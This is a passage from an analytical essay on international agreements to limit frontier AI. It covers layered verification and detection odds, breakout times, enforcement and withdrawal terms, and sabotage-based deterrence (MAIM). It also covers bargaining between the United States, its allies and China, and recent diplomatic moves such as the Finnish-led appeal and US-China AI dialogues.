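Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification: features inside chips, network taps, sensors, whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. If a member evaded one layer, another might still detect it.

Suppose three checks each catch a violation half the time. If they are independent, the chance that all three miss it is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5%, so together they catch it 87.5% of the time. But if all three always succeed or fail together, perhaps because they depend on the same inaccurate register of chips, the second and third checks add nothing and the chance of catching the violation stays at 50%.

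Real checks would probably fall somewhere between these cases. Suppose there is a 20% chance of a failure that defeats all three checks, and they are otherwise independent. They then catch the violation 70% of the time (0.8 × 0.875). Six such checks would raise the figure to only 79%, and no number of checks can raise it above 80%. Keeping three checks but halving the chance of the shared failure to 10% would also raise the figure to 79%.

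A designer should therefore ask whether several of the checks rely on the same thing, such as one company's chips, one team of inspectors or one government's consent. Under the draft treaty, the technical body must pass everything it learns to the United States and China, which also run their own verification, so each has separate evidence about the other. The other members would have much less independent evidence about either country, and would be wise to keep some inspectors and satellites of their own.

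The layers of verification also have to cover every kind of violation. If inspectors catch 95% of forbidden training in declared data centres but only 40% in secret ones, Baker and colleagues would judge the system by the 40%, because a careful violator would use a secret data centre. Adding cameras to declared data centres would make the agreement look safer without raising the 40%.

### Finding out in time

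The other parties must detect a breach early enough to respond before the violator's breakout time ends, which is the period between its decision to break the agreement and its gaining a decisive advantage. Nobody knows how much computing that advantage would take. If it took one training run of 10²⁷ operations, for example, and the violator had 100,000 H100s at a secret site, the run would last 117 days.

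If the others have a 20% chance of noticing the project in each 30-day period, they have a 58% chance of noticing it before the run ends. If they also need 30 days to respond, they have to notice it within the first 87 days, and the chance falls to 48%. The detection term in the compliance condition should count only discoveries that leave enough time to respond.

Better algorithms shorten the time further. Scher and colleagues cite a finding by Ho and colleagues that the computing needed to reach a given level of capability falls to a third of its previous level each year. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer alone, the design behind today's language models, cut the requirement by a factor of about seven.

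| Years of progress at the usual rate | Length of the run | Chance of noticing it before it ends | Chance of noticing it with 30 days left to respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 117 days | 58% | 48% |
| 1 | 39 days | 25% | 6% |
| 2 | 13 days | 9% | 0% |

If AI systems tripled the pace of research, one year of progress would shorten the run from 117 days to about four. That year would equal three at the usual rate, and it would also make small groups of chips more dangerous. Sixteen H100s could train in 27 days a model as capable as one that had once taken them two years. To maintain the original protection, inspectors would then have to look for hardware less powerful than a single H100, which would mean monitoring ordinary people's computers. Scher and colleagues think such monitoring would be wrong even if it were possible, and this is one of their main reasons for restricting research as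 well as chips.

Members can lengthen the breakout time by limiting the chips and factories available to a violator. The draft treaty allows limits on chip production so that no country can build up a large surplus. Destroying existing chips and closing the factories would lengthen the breakout time far more, since a violator might then need a decade or longer to rebuild. Scher and colleagues prefer to keep the chips and monitor them, because people would otherwise lose the benefits of AI they already use. Monitoring requires inspectors to tell what the chips are doing, which they cannot yet do reliably. Until they can, an agreement that leaves large data centres running needs either many permanent inspectors or slower connections between the chips.

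## Enforcement, withdrawal and deterrence

Finding a violation early helps only if the other parties can stop the violator. Their responses differ in speed and in how many governments have to agree. The fastest require either control over something the violator needs or a government willing to attack. Sanctions would probably take too long to stop a violator that needed only four months.

### Responses, from fastest to slowest

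The times below are rough estimates.

| Response | How soon it could take effect | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|
| Withholding decryption keys or shutting down data centres | Minutes to hours | Enough key-holders, such as four of the nine founders in MacAskill's plan |
| Cutting off access to models | Hours | The supplier or its government |
| Force | Days or weeks, if plans are ready | One government |
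| Sabotage | Weeks or months, including preparation | One government |
| Sanctions | Months or years | Most of the violator's main trading partners |
| Ending chip supplies | A year or more, because existing chips keep working | The few countries that supply chips and chipmaking equipment |

Withholding keys and cutting off access carry little risk of war, but neither works on a party that already has a usable copy of the model weights. Ending chip supplies would hurt a follower more than a leader, because the leader already has more chips. If the leader were the United States, Taiwan would also have to act against the country it relies on for protection.

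Sanctions have a mixed record. The UN Security Council lifted most of its sanctions on Iran after Iran agreed in 2015 to limit its nuclear programme, so the sanctions may have helped produce that deal. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. The Council did not impose the sanctions that Scher and colleagues cite until after that test, and North Korea kept building weapons. Sanctions may have even less effect on a state whose AI systems could soon replace what it imports.

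Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, members would normally try trade restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council first. As a last resort, a member could hack, seize or bomb the violator's chips, provided it announced what it was targeting and what would make it stop. The others would promise not to retaliate.

One member could launch such an attack alone, and the treaty's Executive Council would review it afterwards. But only the Council can make a formal finding against a violator, and the United States and China could each block a finding against itself, just as it could block an inspection. If one did so, the other could respond only on its own, including by force. The treaty could offer a safer route by listing moderate penalties that start automatically when a party refuses an inspection, unless the other members vote to stop them.

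### Four months or twelve

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, uses two figures from Epoch AI for how fast a country could build a frontier data centre. The fastest construction so far took about four months, and the fastest planned for a gigawatt site is 12 months. If a violator already has the chips and gains a decisive advantage as soon as its data centre is finished, its breakout time is about 120 days with the four-month build and 365 days with the 12-month build.

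As in the earlier breakout example, the others have a 20% chance of noticing the project in each 30-day period. The draft treaty gives a suspected party 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself. It must then open a site within 24 hours of the Council's call for an inspection. If the inspection and the talks about how to respond last another two weeks, the decision takes 20 days in all.

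With a breakout time of *T* days and a response that needs *r* days to work, the chance of noticing early enough is

1 − 0.8^((*T* − 20 − *r*)/30)

or zero if no time is left.

| Response | Assumed days until it works (*r*) | Four-month breakout | Twelve-month breakout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withheld keys or shutdown | 1 | 52% | 92% |
| Sabotage or force | 30 | 41% | 90% |
| Sanctions | 180 | 0% | 71% |
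| Ending chip supplies | 365 | 0% | 0% |

These figures assume that every response works once it takes effect, so the true chances are lower. A slow penalty can still deter a violator that expects to suffer it later, but not one that expects to be beyond punishment in four months.

Better detection would help more than faster decisions. In the four-month case, cutting decision time from 20 days to six would raise the chance of a timely shutdown from 52% to 57%. Adding a second, independent detection method as good as the first would raise it to 77%. Lengthening the breakout time to 12 months would do more than either, which is a reason to limit how much spare data-centre capacity any party may hold.

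### Leaving lawfully

A party that withdraws openly gives the others a warning that a cheat would not, but an easy exit can make leaving attractive. Under the best design in the compliance table, a 14% share is enough to keep a strong party in. If that party can leave lawfully and nobody tries to stop it, it needs a 38% share to stay.

Scher and colleagues propose severe terms for leaving. A state must give 12 months' notice and hand over or permanently disable its large groups of chips and its advanced chipmaking equipment, and it can still be attacked if it later works towards superintelligence. If these terms cut its chance of success to 10%, it would gain nothing by leaving, whatever its share. But a government determined to build frontier AI would then have little reason to give notice and might cheat instead. Finke warns that a treaty that leaves states too little freedom makes violations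 more likely.

Finke would let a state leave the treaty after "extraordinary events" with four months' notice, and would let it keep its chips. This is because a country that has not signed might obtain enough chips to train at the treaty's limit and begin building a data centre. Members would then need to be free of the limit in time to stay ahead. If no outsider had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI, Finke would not recommend a withdrawal clause.

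Four months' notice is short for a treaty. Finke cites a study of 86 international agreements in which about 70% had longer notice periods. The short period also favours the member that withdraws over those that remain. Finke's limit applies to training, so a member could build a data centre during the notice period and start training on the day its withdrawal took effect. A run of 10²⁷ operations on 100,000 H100s would take 117 days, which would give the other members nearly eight months from the notice to respond before the model was finished. Sanctions that needed six months to work could still succeed if the other members imposed them within about eight weeks of the notice.

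Under a compromise, a departing state would keep its chips but lose its decryption keys, access to shared models and supply of new chips on the day it gave notice. This would penalize withdrawal without requiring a state to disarm first. The members should also agree in advance who decides whether a withdrawal is valid. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1993, reversed it before the notice period ended, and announced its withdrawal again in 2003, but many members still do not accept that it left.

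### When the limits should end

An agreement also needs a way to end once it has achieved its purpose. Finke examined eight treaties on weapons and the environment, including START, the Washington Naval Treaty and the Paris Agreement, and found that none sets criteria for ending the treaty when that has happened. They mostly specify how a dissatisfied state can leave.

Good criteria for lifting limits on AI are hard to write because companies would have large sums at stake in meeting them. A rule that lifted the limits after a period without AI accidents would give anyone who wanted to keep them a reason to stage an accident. If experts had to declare AI safe, governments might weigh the risks differently and resent losing the decision. If the limits had a fixed expiry date, developers could spend the last year preparing to race.

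Finke therefore recommends limiting AI training immediately and deciding later how to relax the limits. A new organisation would have five years to propose conditions covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. The precedent is the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, which committed states to research and led to the binding Montreal Protocol two years later. The convention did not restrict emissions, but Finke would restrict training from the start because AI advances much faster than the ozone layer thinned.

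If the members could not agree on conditions after five years, they could extend the agreement for two more years or end it. A leader that wanted to be free of the limits could refuse every proposal and every extension. Finke suggests that the agreement of some members could be enough to move to the next stage, which would remove that veto. A body meant to prevent sole control would also need a condition, which Finke does not list, that raising the limit would not let one party pull far ahead.

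### The threat of sabotage

States might deter a bid for sole control without a treaty by threatening to sabotage the attempt. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a regime in which "any state's aggressive bid for unilateral AI dominance is met with preventive sabotage". *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests that a similar regime may arise by default, but expresses considerable uncertainty about its stability.

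The argument for deterrence starts from the fear that a state with sole control of superintelligence might be able to overpower every rival, even one with nuclear weapons. No rival could trust a promise that it would not. Rivals also have the means to interfere. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) point out in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that frontier data centres are expensive, give off a lot of heat and are hard to put underground. Most developers have weak security, and other states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. Rivals would start with covert sabotage and could escalate to open cyberattacks, then to strikes on data centres and wider hostilities. A government that expected this response would conclude that seeking sole control was not worthwhile.

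Under MAIM, rivals sabotage the project before it succeeds, whereas nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. They argue that it can therefore work even if nobody can prove who carried out the sabotage.

Under the compliance condition, the strong party in the earlier example needs a 70% share to hold back when there are no safeguards. If rivals could sabotage four out of five attempts at sole control, it would need only 6% (0.2 × 0.8 − 0.1). That share need not come from a treaty, because it can come from whatever the party would have if nobody won. But if its government believed that sole control was worth three times everything the parties now share, it would need 38% even with the same threat of sabotage. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from MIRI, where Scher and colleagues work, doubts that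 sabotage would deter a state that saw the stakes as total.

### Unclear red lines

A threat works best if the other side knows what would trigger it. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, argue that AI has no equivalent of a missile launch, because a country can approach superintelligence in small steps, none of which seems worth a war. MIRI adds that developers often cannot predict what a new model will be able to do, and that they can make it much more capable after training. A foreign government would know even less than the developers about what the model could do.

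Hendrycks and Khoja propose a red line at the point where a huge number of AI systems do AI research without people. They argue that red lines do not have to be exact. American generals have suggested that the United States might respond with nuclear weapons to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on its infrastructure. They have not said how destructive the attack would have to be, yet no state has used a cyberattack to bring down the American grid.

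That comparison only partly answers the objection. Everyone would notice if the American grid failed, however vague the threat had been. But outsiders cannot easily see how much of a company's research is done by AI systems, so a rival might attack too late or attack a project that had not crossed the line.

Faster AI research would make this worse. Hendrycks and Khoja report David Abecassis's concern that fully automated research could produce superintelligence in days or weeks. They reply that most projections give months to years, and that states could set earlier red lines if they had better information. Under the assumptions above, a joint decision alone takes 20 days, so a state could not wait for one if superintelligence took two weeks to develop. It would have to prepare its attack in advance and decide alone, when a mistake would be most likely.

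### Delay, hidden sites and escalation

Sabotage might also do too little damage. A developer whose training run is corrupted can restore an earlier copy of the model. MIRI notes that even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably hit only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the tabletop exercises MIRI describes, the United States and China often sabotaged each other covertly, and both kept making progress, but more slowly.

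This objection is strongest for someone who wants to prevent superintelligence altogether, as MIRI does. Preventing a monopoly may take less, because a seven-month lead disappears if sabotage delays the leader seven months more than its rival. A defender of MAIM, commenting on Wildeford and Delaney's essay, counts stealing model weights as sabotage because it narrows the gap between states. Neither delaying the leader nor stealing its weights would be enough if the leader's systems had already begun to speed up its research much faster than its rival's.

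A leader could protect its project by hiding it, spreading it over many sites or putting it underground. Hendrycks and Khoja think this would take so much time and money that the leader would fall behind, and that rivals would treat it as evidence of hostile plans. They are probably right about the largest training runs today, but if better methods allowed smaller runs, protection would take less time and money. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, deterrence would depend on missile threats alone and become dangerously unstable.

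Even a missile threat may not be believable. Wildeford and Delaney point to the 2018 US nuclear posture review, which allowed for a nuclear response to a cyberattack that did enough damage. China might do nothing if it decided that American dominance was a smaller risk than nuclear war. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the race for superintelligence creates this danger with or without MAIM, and that gradual, announced steps give both sides chances to stop.

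Gradual steps probably make accidents less likely. Because an attacker loses little through limited sabotage, the threat is easier to believe, but an attack is also more likely. Under Powell's condition, a declining power attacks when the rising side's gain in strength exceeds what both would lose by fighting, and limited sabotage reduces that loss. MAIM could therefore produce frequent small attacks instead of restraint, much as it did in the exercises.

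### Joint control of compute

The Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy, a proposal that builds on MAIM, would put most frontier compute under an international organisation. The organisation would gather chips into a few monitored sites, develop frontier models there and let members use them for approved purposes. At first its executive would have strong powers, like the High Authority of the European Coal and Steel Community, but a large enough minority of member states could impose a pause even if the executive objected.

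The organisation could punish a member by cutting off its access to the newest models, then to all advanced models, and finally to compute. Member states would also hold off-switches, and about 30% of them acting together could shut down a site. In a group of 20, that is six states, so a government protecting a dangerous project would need at least 15 on its side, including itself. The sites would be far from cities, and as a last resort any state with the means could strike them.

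This would make red lines much clearer, because any large training run outside the approved sites would break the rules. It would also give small states some power over enforcement, which MAIM leaves to states able to carry out sabotage. But hosts would gain more by seizing a few large sites than by seizing today's scattered data centres, and the off-switches would have to work before a host could copy the weights.

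The final safeguard is the least convincing. If the host were the United States, a French or British strike would mean attacking a much stronger nuclear power. Under the proposal, European governments would announce early, in deliberately ambiguous terms, what kinds of AI development would lead them to intervene. That might persuade Washington to negotiate, or to protect its data centres better and share less.

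### What a threat needs from an institution

Hendrycks and Khoja say that the simplest forms of MAIM need no treaty, while more stable forms would include verification and enforcement. They expect deterrence to come first, because states will not accept inspectors without a strong reason. MIRI finds this circular because a state needs inspections to know when to carry out the threat that is supposed to secure them. Spying may provide enough information at first, but mistakes would be common.

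An institution could also reward restraint. Hendrycks and Khoja quote an objection from Iskander Rehman and colleagues that a state which stops its AI programme loses it just as surely as one whose programme is sabotaged. If so, a government may as well continue. The choice changes if states that stop can keep their access to shared models, their income from them and a vote on what happens next, while states that continue lose all three. Threats alone cannot provide these benefits, and they give nothing to countries too weak to threaten anyone.

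MIRI would move the red lines back to things outsiders can see, such as advanced chip factories or large concentrations of compute. Such a line would be much easier to apply if every party declared its large data centres in a shared register. Any undeclared data centre would then be a violation whatever it was computing, just as any bomb-material plant outside the Atomic Development Authority would have been. Intelligence agencies can probably find a site with 10,000 chips, and they would not have to guess how close its models were to superintelligence. A declared data centre could still cross a line unseen by switching from serving customers to automated research, so deterring this would require inspectors inside the building.

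## Getting leaders and followers to join

Inspectors can enter a data centre only if the host government lets them in, and the country with the most capable AI, for now the United States, gives up the most by agreeing. Its allies can offer some things in return and have a few ways to put pressure on it if it refuses, but most of these would count for more in a crisis than they do today.

### What might persuade the United States

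MacAskill's plan for a joint project, which Forethought published, would let the United States decide most questions alone, so he thinks the country might join without very strong pressure. It would also share the cost with its partners, recruit more easily and get priority for advanced chips. The partners might also promise to sell the best chips only to the project.

An offer to share costs is weak today because private companies pay for most American AI. Abecassis and colleagues expected these companies to spend over $300 billion on infrastructure in 2025. The offer would be worth more if a single training run cost $1 trillion.

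Talent may be a stronger incentive for the US to join an international project. MacAskill expects foreign researchers to become nervous about building AGI for a country that would then dominate their own, and he expects some of the best American researchers to avoid a purely national project. But the US government has not always put foreign talent first. An order it issued in June cut off Anthropic's foreign employees from the company's newest models.

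A secure supply of chips is the strongest offer, but the United States may be able to get it without sharing control. A reporter asking a question at a Chinese foreign ministry briefing said that the United States had signed an agreement on AI supply chains with nine countries by mid-November 2026 (曾, 2026, *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通*).

The most powerful threat on MacAskill's list is to withhold chips or the Dutch lithography machines that print them. Any cut in chip supplies would take effect slowly, and the Netherlands would be acting against a country it relies on for defence. Selling the machines to China instead would be an even sharper break with that country.

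A recent case suggests that threats to supply do not easily change American policy on AI. China had suspended a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and other critical minerals to the United States, and the suspension was due to end in late November. Washington still tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips on 16 November, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Chip machines may matter more than minerals, but the Dutch government would also have more to lose from withholding them than China would from withholding minerals.

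MacAskill also lists threats to forbid citizens to work on American AI projects, to close markets to American AI, and even to launch cyberattacks or go to war. A democracy would struggle to stop its researchers from working in California, and no American ally would credibly threaten war over AI today. MacAskill accepts that many of these threats look unlikely now, but he expects governments to behave very differently if they believe that AGI is close and that another country's AGI could leave them powerless.

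### Signing before anyone knows who will win

Two countries that are equally likely to win a race have good reason to insure each other. Suppose the prize is 100 and each country values a share of *x* at √*x*, so each extra unit is worth less than the last. An even chance of the whole prize is worth 0.5 × √100, or 5. A guaranteed share of 25 is also worth 5, so each country would accept anything above 25. Those two minimum shares add up to 50, which leaves another 50 to bargain over.

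A leader whose chance of winning is *p* needs a share of 100 × *p*², and the follower needs 100 × (1 − *p*)². That leaves 200 × *p* × (1 − *p*).

| Leader's chance of winning | Share the leader needs | Share the follower needs | Left to bargain over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25 | 25 | 50 |
| 70% | 49 | 9 | 42 |
| 90% | 81 | 1 | 18 |
| 99% | 98 | 0.01 | 2 |

An agreement also has drawbacks, such as inspections and lost secrets. If these reduced its value by 20, the countries could still reach a bargain when the leader's chance was 70%, but not when it was 90%.

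These numbers are illustrative and depend on governments disliking risk. A government that valued the prize in proportion to its size would want at least half of it in exchange for giving up an even chance of winning it all, and two such governments would gain nothing from insurance. They might still sign to avoid a shared catastrophe or the cost of racing.

The United States leads China by six or seven months, so American officials may put their chance of winning well above half. American companies overtake each other far more often, so insurance should be easier to arrange among them than between the two governments.

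A harder problem is that governments may not see what they are insuring against until the winner is almost known. MacAskill considers two situations. In one, American leaders expect AI to matter about as much as electricity or the internet, and saving money is one of the better reasons to join. In the other, they think an intelligence explosion is possible, perhaps with algorithms becoming 100,000 times more efficient within a year, so they would accept much larger costs and take their allies' threats more seriously. He thinks the second situation makes a joint project more likely but is itself less likely to occur.

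American leaders could be convinced by their own country's sudden progress, but that progress would also lead them to demand more in return for joining. MacAskill suggests making political leaders more aware of a possible intelligence explosion in the near term. If that worked while leads were still short, it would make more bargains possible. Governments that remained doubtful could sign terms that took effect only if independent tests showed AI research speeding up sharply. They would give up little by accepting such terms, because they would expect never to have to honour them.

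### A programme without the United States

Followers can ask for more if they have another way to get frontier AI. In their Oxford blueprint, Abecassis and colleagues propose that mid-sized economies, which they call "AI bridge powers", develop it together. They argue that a country could not get both competitive AI and independence by buying access to closed models, adopting open ones or supporting national companies. Open models, for example, come with licences, and Meta's forbids most military uses. A government could also stop its companies from releasing open models once the models became dangerous enough.

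The cost looks manageable in the blueprint's projections. The cost of the leading training run would rise from about $0.5 billion in 2025 to $6.6 billion in 2028, and that of the leading chip cluster from $3 billion to $20.6 billion. The European Union had already committed more than €20 billion to AI computing.

Abecassis and colleagues warn that the method behind these projections has serious limitations. The figures also cover only one run and one cluster, while leading companies may pay for several a year. If the cost of a run kept growing 2.4-fold a year, as the blueprint assumes, it would reach about $38 billion in 2030. MacAskill's figure of $1 trillion by the end of the decade is about 26 times as high. A group of mid-sized economies could probably afford the lower amount, but the higher one would strain any coalition without the United States.

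The blueprint relies on five European "gigafactories" for compute, each with at least 100,000 specialised chips by 2027. If those chips were only as fast as H100s and worked together perfectly, they could complete 10²⁷ operations in about 23 days, but linking distant sites would waste some of that capacity. American companies sell much of the hardware, so the US government could block the programme by refusing exports. Its June order on Anthropic's models made no exception for allies.

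The blueprint's case on talent is weaker than it looks. Of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers, 87 either work in or come from countries other than the United States and China. But the 87 include people who have built careers at American companies and may not want to leave. Citation counts are also a poor measure of who can run a very large training project.

Abecassis and colleagues reply that the partnership need not match American spending. DeepSeek and the French company Mistral came fairly close to the frontier while spending less, and a public project could concentrate on new methods and on reliable models for sensitive industries. Even a failed attempt would leave its members with data centres, datasets and trained staff. These are good reasons to try, but they do not show that the partnership would keep up if a leader's advantage began to compound.

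A successful programme would give customers and governments another supplier, which would reduce the value of sole control. It would also add a competitor, which makes developers race harder in Gan's baseline model. To avoid some of this danger, the allies could buy as many chips as possible and promise to use them only in an international project, an option MacAskill mentions.

### Markets and a prior coalition

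Followers also have customers. Suppose five follower economies each provide 6% of a developer's income, and meeting their safety rules would cost it 10% of that income. If only one of them adopted the rules, the developer would rather leave that market than comply. If all five adopted the same rules, leaving would cost it 30%, so it would have good reason to stay.

Carrying out the threat would also hurt the five, because their businesses and hospitals would lose the best models. The harm would be smaller while open models trail by only a few months, or if a joint programme supplies a substitute. The threat would put little pressure on a leader that could earn enough from its AI systems at home.

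Safety rules alone would leave a leader with the full payoff from controlling frontier AI. The coalition could also demand a share of the income the leader earns in its markets, access to the newest model on the day of its release, or a copy of the model in a member's data centre. A developer would resist these conditions more than safety rules, so the coalition would need a larger market to impose them.

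MacAskill wants a small group of democracies to form such a coalition before they negotiate with the United States. Otherwise the United States could offer the Netherlands good terms for its lithography machines and give the others little. To prevent this, the members would have to agree on minimum terms and promise not to sign separate deals. A small group could also move faster than a large one.

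Such a group would probably alarm China if it looked like a closed bloc. 曾 reports that China's foreign ministry objected to exclusive circles in AI when asked about the American supply-chain agreement. MacAskill's plan encourages China to join later, but by then others would have written the terms.

### How far governments have moved

On 21 September 2026, leaders of 20 countries and the president of the European Commission issued a joint appeal, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, organised it. The other countries were Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates.

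They want companies to accept mandatory testing before release, and governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents, but they do not ask anyone to slow down. They also ask UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI crosses capability thresholds.

The United States, China and India did not sign. Britain, France, Italy and Poland had not signed at the launch either, according to DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”*. Australia, Canada, Germany and the Netherlands did sign, and they are four of the eight countries that MacAskill wants as founders alongside the United States. They could be the beginning of a coalition, but they have only endorsed a text and have not agreed to bargain together.

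Stubb would prefer a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency within the United Nations. enikos.gr's *AI* reports that he left the UN connection open so that nobody would reject the idea for that reason alone, an indirect reference to Trump's scepticism about the organisation. Trump's objection goes beyond the choice of organisation, as he has declared that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

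Washington has been more willing to talk to Beijing directly. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng held a first dialogue on AI during trade talks in New York in September, according to 央视新闻's *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*. On 25 September, after Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington, the White House announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the dialogue was to meet by November.

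The agenda was modest. 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* predicted that the two sides would discuss how to classify risks, which incidents to report, and how to give more countries a voice. Bessent said they would also share good practices for testing models before release, according to Business Standard's *US, China must stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation, rivalry* (2026). On 17 November, neither side had still said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

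Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any major military operation. VOA notes that no written statement mentions the agreement, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reported that Bessent also said American laboratories needed to keep their lead as a defence against dangerous Chinese models. A government that sees its lead as protection will want a lot in return for giving it up.

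The two governments set the next dialogue for 27 November, according to 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. Whether it took place remains unconfirmed.

### Safety standards and a smaller prize

Proposed bodies can be classified by whether, if they worked perfectly, being the only holder of frontier AI would be worth less. Even if every developer passed a body's safety tests and reported every incident, a sole leader would still have the income, the military advantage and the power over others. The Finnish-led appeal, the US-China dialogue and the White House Accord are official proposals of this kind, which address safety but not the payoff to sole control. The designs that would share frontier AI or put it under joint control, including the Oxford blueprint and MacAskill's project, come from researchers.

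The institution in the Finnish-led appeal comes closest to doing both. Verification can raise the chance of catching a bid for sole control, but only if states have first promised not to make one. The appeal also calls for countries in all regions to have access to scientific capacity and expertise, which is much less than access to the most capable models.

Its supporters already want states to meet when AI crosses a capability threshold. The founding treaty could also require the leader, once its model crosses that threshold, to give the other members access to the model or a share of the income from it. This would not require a second body. The leader would be more likely to accept such a clause before anyone knew which country would cross the threshold first.
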